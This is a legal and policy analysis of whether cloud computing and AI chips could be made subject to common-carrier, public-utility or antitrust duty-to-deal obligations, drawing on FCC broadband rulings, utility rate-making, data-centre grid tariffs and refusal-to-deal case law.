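The Telecommunications Act of 1996 turned basic and enhanced services into statutory categories. "Telecommunications" means transmitting information that the user chooses, between points that the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". Selling this to the public for a fee is a telecommunications service, a definition that echoes the common law's holding-out test. An information service offers a "capability" for generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, using or making available information over a telecommunications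 link. A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services.

Broadband was hard to classify because customers buy a line and internet access together. The classification mattered for net neutrality rules, which forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the FCC could impose such rules only on Title II common carriers.

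| Year | The FCC's classification | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Internet access is an information service; a high-speed telephone line sold without internet access is a telecommunications service | No decision in the later litigation turned on it |
| 2002 | Cable broadband is an information service | The Supreme Court upheld the FCC in 2005 |
| 2015 | Broadband is a telecommunications service | The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC |
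| 2018 | Broadband is an information service | The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC |
| 2024 | Broadband is a telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit set the order aside in January 2025 |

Judges could uphold opposite readings of one statute because they deferred to any reasonable interpretation by the agency. After the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, the Sixth Circuit had to find the best reading itself. Judge Richard Griffin's opinion rests on the word "capability". The FCC argued that broadband providers merely connect people to websites, which process the information. Griffin answered that a provider only has to give customers the ability to retrieve information, even if others store and process it, and that broadband plainly does this.

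The FCC objected that on this reading an ordinary telephone call would be an information service, since callers get information from the person at the other end. Griffin replied that the Act means information in recorded form, whereas a telephone company transmits what a speaker creates. He treated voicemail and call menus as extras that don't change the nature of the call. The reply is a little strained, because someone who calls a recorded timetable retrieves stored information over a basic service. Still, the telephone network mainly offers conversation, while the internet mainly offers access to stored data.

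Under Computer I, the FCC exempted computing from common carrier duties but kept those duties on the communications lines it used. After the ruling, the home and mobile broadband services that most people use to reach the internet have no federal common carrier duty either, though state net neutrality laws remain in effect, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported.

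### Could an agency make cloud providers carriers?

The FCC's 2024 order named cloud computing and machine learning among the ways that online companies transform and process information. Griffin wrote in the broadband case that everyone agreed such companies provide information services. He did not need to decide the point, so his statement is not a binding ruling on Amazon's or Microsoft's products. The statute supports it, however, because its definition of an information service includes storing and processing information, which is what a rented virtual machine does.

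The best common-law argument for treating a rented machine as common carriage is that the customer supplies the software and the provider adds nothing. Under the 1996 Act, that argument counts against carriage, because a provider that merely supplies the capability to process data is offering an information service, whoever does the processing. IaaS is therefore almost certainly an information service, and the classification is even clearer for platforms and finished software.

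A cloud provider's network link might be a telecommunications service if the provider offered it to the public and it carried data unchanged between two points the customer chose. The FCC could then regulate the link, but that would not give the agency power over the processors at either end.

The FCC also has "ancillary" jurisdiction, an implied power to support the duties that Congress expressly gave it. The D.C. Circuit noted in 1982 that enhanced services fell within this jurisdiction, but it is unlikely to be enough to impose common carriage on cloud providers. The same court later held that the FCC could not use its general powers to impose common-carrier duties on companies outside Title II, as its 2010 net neutrality rules had done. A milder rule, like the one that required mobile networks to offer each other commercially reasonable roaming terms, would be easier to defend as something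 short of common carriage. But the FCC could attach the roaming rule to radio licences, and renting out processors does not require a radio licence.

A carriage duty for cloud compute would therefore need a new statute. Even for broadband, the FCC will generally have no direct role "absent action by Congress", according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). An agency that claimed authority over the whole cloud industry under existing law would also face the objection that this is a "major question", which an agency may settle only with clear authority from Congress. The judges who suspended the 2024 order before the final ruling thought that classifying broadband was probably such a question, but Griffin's panel did not reach the issue. A state legislature could pass its own cloud statute, but the survival of state net neutrality laws does not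 settle whether federal law would override it.

Congress could also choose how much of Title II to borrow. When the FCC classified broadband providers as carriers in 2024, it waived most of the traditional requirements, including price regulation and published tariffs.

### Werbach's network utility

Werbach argued in 2011 that the cloud had revived the computer utility and that the FCC should take up the questions it had avoided in Computer I. He expected customers to become dependent on cloud providers because large data centres are cheaper to run, pooling many customers smooths out peaks in demand, and providers can learn from the data they collect. A start-up that buys its own servers, for example, risks outages if it underestimates demand and wasted money if it overestimates. Werbach illustrated the possible consequences of such dependence with Amazon's decision to drop WikiLeaks, which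 had moved to Amazon's cloud while publishing leaked US diplomatic cables. Amazon may have acted under pressure from American officials.

Werbach's remedies are milder than the word "utility" suggests, and he expected them to be "less drastic" than common carrier regulation. He wanted regulators to oversee the connections between networks, capacity and reliability, the handling of customers' data, and openness about technical standards and network management. The nondiscrimination rules he had in mind would mostly bind the network operators that carry a cloud provider's traffic, and so would protect the provider. As he describes it, nothing in this agenda would have obliged Amazon to keep WikiLeaks as a customer. In a later essay, *Is Uber a Common Carrier?*, he suggests that carriage and utility ideas can still frame the regulation of companies that operate over the network, once lawyers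 stop associating those ideas with monopoly and price control.

Werbach also conceded that cloud computing did not meet the conditions under which the FCC had said it would regulate, such as natural monopoly. In 2011 no company dominated the market, and newcomers could enter cheaply. That point is weaker now that three providers hold 61% of the market and a large training cluster costs far more than a newcomer can easily raise. The FCC said in 1970 that this sort of structural change would make it reconsider, but the market is still less concentrated than telephone service was when Congress wrote Title II for a single national network.

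A harder objection is that equal treatment is difficult to police in processing. Transmission succeeds when the data arrive as the customer sent them, so a regulator can tell fairly easily whether two customers got the same service. Processing has no such simple measure. Robert Fano, who led an early time-sharing project at MIT, listed "a great variety of services" among the computer utility's advantages over electricity. Because of that variety, a regulator would have to decide which combinations of chips, networking and software were alike enough to compare, and decide again with each new product. Werbach himself warns that companies will shape their services to fall outside a regulated category.

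The objection is weaker for standard virtual machines than for negotiated training clusters, because a regulator could check whether everyone can get a virtual machine at the list price. A carriage rule would therefore be easier to enforce for virtual machines, even though customers already have the most choice there and being refused a training cluster does more damage.

### Content delivery and inference by the token

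A content-delivery network keeps copies of a customer's web pages and videos on servers in many places and sends each visitor a copy from one nearby. It is probably an information service, the category in which the FCC put text messages in 2018. Although the files normally arrive unaltered, as they would with simple transmission, the company also stores them and lets visitors retrieve them, and the statute's definition of an information service lists both activities. Computer II likewise treated a service as enhanced if it involved interaction with stored information, even if the content stayed the same. The Sixth Circuit left open whether caching, the practice of keeping such copies, helps make broadband an information service.

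A company's legal duties can depend on which part of its business is considered, as a 2010 dispute between Level 3 and Comcast shows. Level 3, which operated long-distance internet lines, took on Netflix as a customer, and Comcast wanted payment for the extra video traffic reaching its subscribers. Level 3 said it was a user of Comcast's network, delivering an information service, while Comcast regarded it as another carrier trying to avoid carriers' terms. Werbach sees a good legal argument that long-distance internet transport is telecommunications, because it moves information unchanged. A company that both stores and transports a film could then owe carrier duties for the transport but remain free to refuse the storage, even though losing either could cut a video service off from its viewers.

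Inference, the running of a trained AI model to produce answers, is an easier case. The 1996 Act classifies a service by what it does with information, and here the customer sends a question and gets back newly generated text. The test is the same even though sellers commonly meter inference like electricity, charging for each token (a short piece of text) that the customer sends or the model returns. If the customer picks an openly available model and the seller only runs it, the reply still differs from the query, and the seller is still offering a capability to generate and process information. Title II therefore gives a customer no right to buy tokens from a company that refuses to sell them.

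## Public utility regulation and the electricity company's duty to serve

Neither the common law of carriage nor US telecommunications law gives customers a right to rent processors, so a legislature that wanted to create one would need another model. Nie and colleagues propose the electricity company. A common carrier may turn customers away when it is full, but an electricity company must plan and build for the demand it expects. In exchange, it usually gets protection from competitors.

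### The utility bargain

Lawyers call this exchange the "regulatory compact". In *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia took its definition of the term from a 2006 Supreme Court of Canada ruling. The company receives the exclusive right to sell in a defined area, at rates that give it the opportunity to earn its investors a fair return. In return, it must serve every customer in that area adequately and reliably, and a regulator controls its rates and some of its operations.

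Under British Columbia's Utilities Commission Act, nobody may build or run a new utility without a certificate that "public convenience and necessity" require it, which keeps competitors out. A utility must supply any premises within 200 metres of an existing line if the owner or occupier asks. For premises farther away, the provincial commission can order a connection and make the customer pay some or all of the cost. The utility must offer service "without undue discrimination" to everyone who is reasonably entitled to it and agrees to pay the established rates. It must also publish those rates and file a long-term plan that estimates future demand and describes the facilities it will build to meet that demand.

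A utility can't withdraw from this duty on its own. In British Columbia, only the commission can relieve it, after a hearing and for proper cause. US law has similar rules. Under the Natural Gas Act, for example, an interstate pipeline company needs federal approval before abandoning a service. Amazon's standard cloud terms require only 30 days' notice.

### From grain warehouses to milk

In Munn v. Illinois, a grain warehouse case decided in March 1877, the US Supreme Court relied partly on market structure. Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen large grain warehouses and agreed on prices each year, and Chief Justice Morrison Waite thought this might amount to a "virtual" monopoly. The owners held no state franchise, but Waite did not think regulation required one. He wrote that if legislatures abused the power to set prices, people should turn to the polls, not the courts.

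Later judges trusted legislatures less and counted few businesses as "affected with a public interest." They struck down price controls on theatre ticket resale in 1927 and on employment agencies in 1928. In New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932), the Court rejected an Oklahoma law that required ice makers to get the same kind of certificate as a utility. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that ice had become a necessity and that a state could reasonably try to prevent wasteful duplication of plants.

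The Court abandoned the list two years later in Nebbia v. New York. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, had sold two quarts of milk and a loaf of bread for 18 cents when the state's milk board had fixed the price of milk at nine cents a quart. Justice Owen Roberts, writing for a majority of five, agreed that the dairy industry was not a public utility and had neither a monopoly nor a public grant. The Court upheld Nebbia's conviction anyway, because there was "no closed class or category" of businesses whose prices a state could regulate. A price law only had to be reasonably related to a proper public purpose and neither arbitrary nor discriminatory.

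Under Nebbia, a legislature does not need to prove that cloud compute is a monopoly or resembles electricity before regulating its price. Whether to treat cloud compute as a utility is therefore mainly a policy question, though the Constitution matters more once a regulator starts setting rates.

### What the company must be able to earn

A regulator that sets a price too low takes the company's property without compensation. The Supreme Court's main statement of this limit is Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas (1944), in which Justice William Douglas held that courts should judge a rate by its overall result and leave the method to the regulator. Investors should be able to earn about as much as they could from businesses with similar risks, and the company should be able to maintain its credit and raise capital.

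Regulators usually start from the revenue that the company needs in a year:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is what the company has invested in its plant, less the depreciation customers have already paid for. The regulator then divides the total among classes of customers and turns it into prices.

To apply this to AI chips, suppose a provider spends $1 billion on 25,000 chips and supporting equipment. The regulator spreads the cost over five years and allows a 10% return. Operating costs are $150 million a year, and the example ignores taxes. In the first year the provider needs $450 million: $200 million for depreciation, $100 million for its return and $150 million for operations. If every chip runs all year, the price is about $2.05 per chip-hour. By the start of the fourth year the rate base has fallen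 to $400 million, so the return falls to $40 million and the price to about $1.78.

But suppose a competitor's newer chips can do the same work for $1 by then. The provider's customers will leave, and it may never recover the remaining $400 million. An electricity company with an exclusive territory could spread the cost of an outdated plant over customers who have no other supplier. A cloud provider has no such customers, and the Constitution would not require regulators to make up its loss. In Market Street Railway v. Railroad Commission (1945), which concerned a failing streetcar company in San Francisco, the Supreme Court held that regulators need not restore value that market forces have destroyed.

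### Is the cloud a utility?

Nie and colleagues argue that people cannot do without the cloud, that scale keeps new suppliers out, that a few companies control the market, and that computing power is uniform enough to meter and sell like electricity.

The argument for necessity relies on everyday examples, such as filing taxes, booking medical appointments, banking and sending messages. Utility law doesn't distinguish between household and commercial needs. An electricity company must supply a sawmill as well as a house, and neither has to prove that it needs the power. The argument therefore survives the objection that these examples show a need for finished services, whereas a laboratory wants a training cluster for commercial reasons. But necessity alone doesn't establish a duty to serve, since food and housing are also necessities and aren't generally regulated as public utilities.

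Nie and colleagues point out that one very large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a real barrier to entry, but it is a weaker reason for exclusive territories than the usual one, natural monopoly. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. A second set of power lines along the same street wastes money because one set could carry all the power, but a second data centre does not if there is enough demand to fill both. Several large providers already operate side by side, and specialists such as CoreWeave have entered the market. A regulator that gave the existing providers exclusive territories would shut out newcomers that offer rejected customers another choice.

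Three cloud providers have 61% of the market, but a household typically has only one electricity network. The claim about market control is stronger for customers who have already chosen a provider, because transfer fees and the need to rewrite software may leave them little practical choice of another. This is a good reason to regulate transfer fees and technical compatibility, but a weaker reason to make every provider accept every new applicant.

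The claim that computing power is uniform is partly a prediction. Nie and colleagues call it "highly quantifiable and meterable" and want regulators to push the market further in that direction. A kilowatt-hour delivered to a given place at a given time is the same whichever plant generated it, but Amazon alone sells more than 200 cloud services and rents hundreds of types of virtual machine. A commission could regulate a few standard products, but providers would have a reason to put their best equipment into the unregulated ones.

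Price regulation could also lead to too much or too little investment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company may buy too much equipment if its permitted profit rises with its rate base. If the regulator instead holds prices down during a shortage, the company has less reason to add capacity, and more customers compete for the existing supply. Guaranteeing that the company recovers its costs would protect investment in chips but shift the risk of obsolescence from shareholders to customers.

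Nie and colleagues add that the technology companies now dominate the electricity market as buyers, and ask why they should be exempt from the regulation that applies to their suppliers. This is the weakest part of the case, because an aluminium smelter can also dominate a local electricity market without making aluminium a utility service.

Several of these objections apply only to the full bargain, and Nie and colleagues ask for much less. They would have state utility commissions enforce transparent prices, nondiscrimination and interoperability, which would let customers combine or switch services more easily. They do not propose exclusive territories, a guaranteed return or a duty to build. Their plan would avoid most of the problems with rate bases and protected incumbents, but it would do little to relieve the chip shortage. It might also raise some start-ups' costs, because the price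 discrimination they criticise includes the steep discounts and credits that providers offer start-ups.

State commissions already know how to hold tariff hearings and compare classes of customers. But a data centre in Ohio can serve a customer in Oregon, and a provider can serve Ohio from Virginia. The same problem arose with electricity in 1927, when the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not set the price of power sold across its border into Massachusetts. Congress closed this regulatory gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935. The Court has since relaxed its test, but commissions would still have trouble regulating one pool of computers under different state rules. Draft federal legislation would avoid that difficulty.

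### Data centres waiting for electricity

Electricity companies are short of capacity, largely because of data centres. Cloud providers are the customers here, and they object when an electricity company treats them differently from its other customers.

AEP Ohio, which runs the electricity network in Columbus and other parts of Ohio, stopped connecting new data centres in 2023. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) ordered it to lift the moratorium as soon as possible and to adopt special terms for data centres. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* covers new centres of 25 megawatts (MW) or more. Customers must commit to a build-up period of up to four years, followed by another eight years. After the build-up period, a centre that contracts for 200 MW must pay for at least 170 MW each month, even if it uses none. It can leave early only after five of those eight years, and must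 then pay three years of minimum charges.

JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft challenged the terms as discriminatory. The commission rejected the claim, finding that data centres bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not (quoted by EPRI, an electricity research institute). If AEP Ohio builds lines for a centre that never opens, someone else has to pay for them. In August 2026 the commission ordered further measures to protect other customers from data centres' effect on energy prices (PUCO 2026).

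AEP Ohio's data center queue shrank quickly once developers had to pay for a place in it. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that developers had expressed interest in more than 30,000 MW, but submitted formal study requests for about 13,000 MW and signed contracts for 5,642 MW. AEP Ohio attributes the drop to speculative projects leaving the queue. The figures don't show how many serious developers also left because they could not afford the commitment.

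AEP Ohio's tariff requires a customer to provide security worth half of its minimum charges over the whole contract, unless it has both a high credit rating and cash of more than ten times that amount. A company as large as Microsoft is far more likely to qualify for the exemption than a small developer. A cloud tariff with similar terms would discourage phantom orders for chips, but it could also exclude the start-ups and universities that a duty to serve is supposed to help. The tariff's resale rule would be easier to copy. A customer may ask to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but it may not profit from the transfer, so it has little reason to reserve capacity just to sell it.

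Texas has concentrated on identifying which connection requests are real and deciding whom to cut off in an emergency. Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, applies to new users of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control their site and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. Large users that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that allows the network company to reduce their supply when the grid operator orders blackouts. A company can therefore have a duty to connect a customer even if the rules require that customer to lose power before others do.

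### The federal proceeding on large loads

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, to standardise how large users (those above 20 MW) connect to the grid. His proposal called for connection in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner". FERC promised in April 2026 to act by the end of June, as Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* reported.

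On 18 June, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction instead of writing a national rule. The law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) explains that this approach lets each operator develop its own terms and limits the scope for litigation. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

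PJM Interconnection, whose grid covers all or part of thirteen states and Washington, DC, expects peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30,000 MW of that. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) found that PJM's terms appeared unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory because they had no proper process for such large customers. It gave PJM 60 days to defend the terms or propose better ones, including procedures for applications and studies, agreements to recover the cost of new lines, and a service for customers willing to limit their use when the grid is under strain. FERC suggested that "large" should mean at least 50 MW.

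FERC had already required PJM to create services of this last kind for data centres that share a site with a power plant, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Cloud providers sell something similar. Amazon's "spot" machines are cheaper than its ordinary ones because Amazon can take them back at short notice. A duty to serve could let a provider meet part of its obligation with interruptible chips, which suit work that can stop and restart.

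PJM then proposed to curtail, or temporarily cut, power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). So by mid-October the federal proceeding had produced no uniform right to connect and no settled rule in PJM for rationing power among those waiting.

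In the June order, FERC also said that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. Legislators drafting a cloud statute would likewise have to decide whether to leave existing contracts alone. If they did, the largest AI developers would keep for years the capacity that providers have already promised them, and new customers would share only the remainder.

### Cryptocurrency miners and undue discrimination

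British Columbia went further and suspended the duty to serve new customers from an entire industry. Cryptocurrency miners had applied to BC Hydro, the publicly owned company that supplies about 95% of the province's electricity, for as much electricity as 1.5 million homes use. In December 2022 the provincial cabinet ordered the utilities commission to relieve BC Hydro of its duty to connect new miners for 18 months. Conifex, a forestry company that had been waiting to connect two 150 MW computing sites, lost its place in the queue and went to court.

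Conifex argued that the order discriminated against it because of how the company planned to use the electricity. Some good precedents supported this argument. In 1907 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Hamilton could not charge distilleries more for water than it charged other businesses. In 1951 an Ontario court held that Cornwall could not cut off a rendering plant's water because the public objected to its fumes, since the statute allowed disconnection only for unpaid bills.

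The Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed Conifex's appeal in March 2025 on two grounds. First, Justice Riley held that a utility may treat a class of customers differently if they use electricity in a distinctive way that affects costs or supply. Miners run their computers almost constantly, and Conifex's two sites would have used more than twice as much energy as BC Hydro's largest existing customer site. Conifex argued that it would pay for its own connection, but Riley answered that this would not cover the effect of so much new demand on everyone else's rates, and that Conifex was assuming an unlimited supply of electricity. Second, he held that the cabinet could suspend the duty to serve for wider policy reasons, which the commission could not have considered on its own, as long as the order did not contradict the broader purposes of the Act.

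Riley considered only whether the cabinet's reading of the Act was reasonable, but his two grounds would lead to different results for computing. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a regulator could put training customers in their own class, with their own prices and queue. A provider that refused a training run because of what the model might later do would be objecting to the purpose, as the city of Cornwall did. On Riley's reasoning, a government with a suitable power could order that refusal as a matter of policy, but a utility would find it harder to refuse on its own.

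Conifex had decided to offer its sites to AI customers instead, but the province soon limited service to them too. In November 2025 it changed the law so that BC Hydro no longer had to serve customers on a first-come, first-served basis. For the two years from February 2026, BC Hydro can offer 300 MW of new capacity to AI data centres and 100 MW to conventional ones, with no more than 145 MW for any one project, according to BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026). Applicants compete on cost-effectiveness for BC Hydro, local economic benefits, control of data within Canada, benefits to First Nations and environmental effects. They must also be able to reduce demand on 24 hours' notice. The Government of British Columbia (2026) expected to notify the winners in September.

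Forestry, mining and liquefied natural gas projects do not have to compete in this way, according to Global News' *B.C. government launches selection process for AI, data centre projects*. British Columbia has also permanently banned new grid connections for cryptocurrency mining. Neighbouring Alberta set an interim limit of 1,200 MW for large users until 2028, and two projects took all of it, with one taking 970 MW.

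### Sharing 10,000 chips among three customers

Rationing rules matter just as much for computing. In another invented example, a provider has 10,000 unused AI chips. Its own laboratory asks for 15,000, a rival laboratory for 8,000 and a university for 2,000, a total of 25,000. All three accept the published terms, and the law forbids undue discrimination.

| Rule | Affiliated laboratory | Rival laboratory | University |
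|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata: everyone gets 40% of the request | 6,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
| First come, first served: the affiliate applies first | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| First come, first served: the affiliate applies last | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Auction: bids of $4, $3 and $1.50 per chip-hour | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Pro rata division is the easiest rule to defend as equal treatment, but customers can get more by exaggerating their requests. If the affiliate asked for 30,000 chips, every customer would get a quarter of its request. The affiliate's share would rise to 7,500, while the rival's would fall to 2,000 and the university's to 500. Minimum charges like Ohio's would discourage exaggeration, since customers would have to pay for most of what they reserved. They would discourage the affiliate less, because its payments go to its own parent.

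The rival may also find 3,200 chips useless if its training run needs 8,000 at once. The provider could instead give customers turns. Over 100 days, the rival and the university could have all the chips they asked for during the first 40 days, and the affiliate could have all 10,000 chips for the other 60. Each would get as many chip-days as under the pro rata rule. This works only if the customers can wait, and whichever goes second may lose an important lead.

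A first-come, first-served rule requires little judgement from the regulator, but the result depends entirely on who applies first. An affiliate of the provider is likely to know when new chips will arrive, so the provider would have to announce capacity to everyone at the same time. Even then, one early customer could take all the capacity.

An auction gives the chips to whoever will pay most, which is often whoever expects to make the most valuable use of them. The university would rarely win. The affiliate also has an advantage, because the $40,000 an hour it bids stays within its corporate group. The group's real cost is the $27,000 an hour that the rival and the university would have paid, and it might accept that loss if it wanted to hold back the rival.

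All of these rules assume that the affiliate has to apply like any other customer. If the provider could treat the affiliate's needs as its own use, it could set aside all 10,000 chips and truthfully tell other customers that it had none to rent. FERC addressed a similar problem in 1996. Its Order No. 888 required electricity companies that owned transmission lines to follow the same published terms as their competitors when using those lines for their own wholesale trades. A cloud statute would need an equivalent rule that covers both laboratories inside the provider and those it partly owns.

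## Essential facilities and refusals to deal in US antitrust law

No US statute stops a cloud provider from reserving its chips for its own AI laboratory. A rival laboratory that the provider turned away would have to rely on antitrust law, mainly section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolising a market or attempting to. The starting point favours the provider, because the Supreme Court held in United States v. Colgate (1919) that a business may choose its customers "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly".

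Courts have made two overlapping exceptions. One requires a monopolist to share a facility that its rivals can't do without. The other forbids a monopolist to stop dealing with a rival if it gives up profit now to weaken the rival later.

### From a railway bridge to the telephone network

The first exception grew out of United States v. Terminal Railroad Association (1912). A group of fourteen railways had bought the two railway bridges at St Louis, the ferry across the Mississippi and the terminals on both banks. No other railway could pass through the city without using them. The Supreme Court ordered the group to let any other railway join on reasonable terms, and to let railways that chose not to join use the facilities on the same terms as members. The Court did not use the phrase "essential facility", which lawyers adopted decades later.

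Otter Tail Power v. United States (1973) applied similar reasoning to a single company. Otter Tail supplied electricity to 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own local networks, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this was illegal monopolisation. Congress had considered making electricity companies common carriers in 1935 but dropped the idea, and the majority thought antitrust law still applied. A company can therefore have a duty to deal under antitrust law even if the legislature has declined to make it a common carrier.

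The usual test comes from MCI v. AT&T, which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, decided in 1983. MCI sold long-distance telephone service and needed connections to AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. The court set out four elements that a plaintiff must prove:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
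3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met all four, because AT&T could have made the connections and nobody could sensibly have built a second local telephone network. The jury had awarded MCI $600 million, which antitrust law automatically tripled, but the appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount of damages.

### Aspen's ski lifts and the retreat that followed

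Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands (1985) is the main case on ending an existing relationship with a rival. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket for all four. Aspen Skiing then demanded a bigger share of the revenue and withdrew from the joint ticket when Highlands refused. It also refused to sell Highlands lift tickets for its three mountains, even at the full public price. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years.

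The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for Highlands. The larger company had turned down sales at full price and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason, so the jury could conclude that it was giving up money to damage a smaller competitor. The Court did not need to decide whether the mountains were an essential facility.

In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Court described Aspen as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The case arose because Verizon had filled rivals' orders for access to its local telephone network slowly or badly. Justice Antonin Scalia gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing. It may discourage the owner and its rivals from investing, it requires judges to set prices and terms that they are poorly placed to set, and it brings competitors together in negotiations where they might collude. He added that the Supreme Court had never recognised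 the essential facilities doctrine, though he saw no need to reject it. He thought the doctrine had no role where a regulator can already order access, as the FCC could.

That last point doesn't help cloud providers, because no US agency can order them to serve a customer. But if Congress gave a regulator effective power to order access to cloud compute, that power would probably end most essential-facilities claims against the providers.

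Trinko is also distinguishable from a cloud case. Scalia pointed out that Verizon did not otherwise sell the network elements its rivals wanted, and offered them only because a statute required it. The ski company in Aspen, by contrast, had refused to sell a rival something it sold to the public. A provider that refuses to rent virtual machines to a competing AI developer, but rents them to anyone else with a payment card, would be much closer to the ski company than to Verizon.

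The Ninth Circuit covers California and Washington State, where Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have their headquarters. In Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm (2020), it reduced the Aspen exception to three conditions. The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing. Its only conceivable purpose must have been to sacrifice short-term gains for higher profits from excluding competition. It must also already sell the product to other, similar customers. A developer that has never had an account can't meet the first condition, so the exception protects existing customers much better than rejected applicants. The exception may also discourage a cautious provider from accepting a rival as a customer.

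Providers can also harm a rival by overcharging it. In Pacific Bell v. linkLine (2009), internet companies complained that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale connections that they could not match its retail prices. The Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell wholesale also has no duty to leave its rivals a profit margin.

Suppose a cloud provider rents chips to a rival laboratory for $3 an hour, while its own laboratory charges $2.80 for the answers a chip produces in an hour. To match that price, the rival would have to lose at least 20 cents an hour. But if running the chip costs the provider only $2 an hour, its retail price is not below cost. Under linkLine, the rival would have no claim unless it could first show that the provider had a duty to deal.

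AliveCor v. Apple shows how hard it is for a company that depends on another's product to establish a duty to deal. AliveCor made an Apple Watch app that checked heart-rate data for irregular rhythms. In 2018 Apple changed the algorithm that produced the data, and AliveCor said the new data were useless for its purpose. Apple released its own irregular-rhythm feature at about the same time. AliveCor argued that Apple should have kept supplying data from the old algorithm, but the Ninth Circuit treated this as a refusal-to-deal claim and ruled for Apple in January 2026. A developer that had built its software around one provider's chips or interfaces would face a similar difficulty if the provider withdrew them.

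### Areeda's critique and two replies

Much of Trinko follows a 1989 article by the Harvard antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, *Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles*. Areeda thought that courts had called facilities essential without explaining why their owners should have to share them. A company normally gains an advantage by building something its rivals lack, and competition depends on that incentive. He thought courts should order sharing only where it was likely to improve competition substantially, and should never impose a duty they could not "explain or adequately and reasonably supervise". If access required day-to-day control of prices and terms, he thought a regulator should oversee it.

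Nikolas Guggenberger (2021), in *Essential Platforms*, wants courts to revive the essential facilities doctrine for large digital platforms. To show that courts could supervise access, he can point to Terminal Railroad, where the Court required the owners of a bridge to give outsiders the same terms as themselves but did not set the price of crossing. An equal-terms rule would work fairly well for virtual machines, which have a list price, but less well for training clusters, because an internal laboratory may pay only a notional price for its chips and negotiated contracts all differ.

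Erik Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, answers the objection about investment by arguing that the harm depends on which market the rival competes in. A firm that has to help a direct competitor copy its main product loses much of the reward for creating it. It loses far less if it only has to serve a company in a neighbouring market, because it is still paid for the use of its main product. Renting chips to a competing AI laboratory is an example of the second case. Amazon would still earn its usual margin on the chips, so a duty to rent them need not make building data centres unprofitable.

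Hovenkamp's argument is persuasive while chips are plentiful. In a shortage, a provider's own laboratory can't use the chips it rents to rivals, and the rental price may not make up for a lost lead in AI. The duty would then affect the provider's investment in models as well as its return on data centres.

### The four elements applied to a large cloud provider

The argument that cloud infrastructure could be an essential facility rests on how much the rest of the AI industry depends on it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but they run on models that run on the computers of a few companies. Some of those companies also sell their own models and applications, so they could have both the means and the motive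 to hold back a competitor.

A plaintiff would first have to show that the provider is a monopolist. In an influential 1945 opinion about the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly too little. Amazon has 26% of the world cloud market. The three leading providers have 61% between them, but courts have generally refused to add up the shares of companies that act independently.

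The plaintiff would do better with a narrower market, such as the rental of connected clusters with thousands of the latest chips. Fewer companies can supply these, and one might have a large share of the supply in a given year. But a court would ask what alternatives a developer had, such as building its own data centre or using slightly older chips. Published market shares don't isolate such clusters, so the plaintiff would have to collect the figures through litigation.

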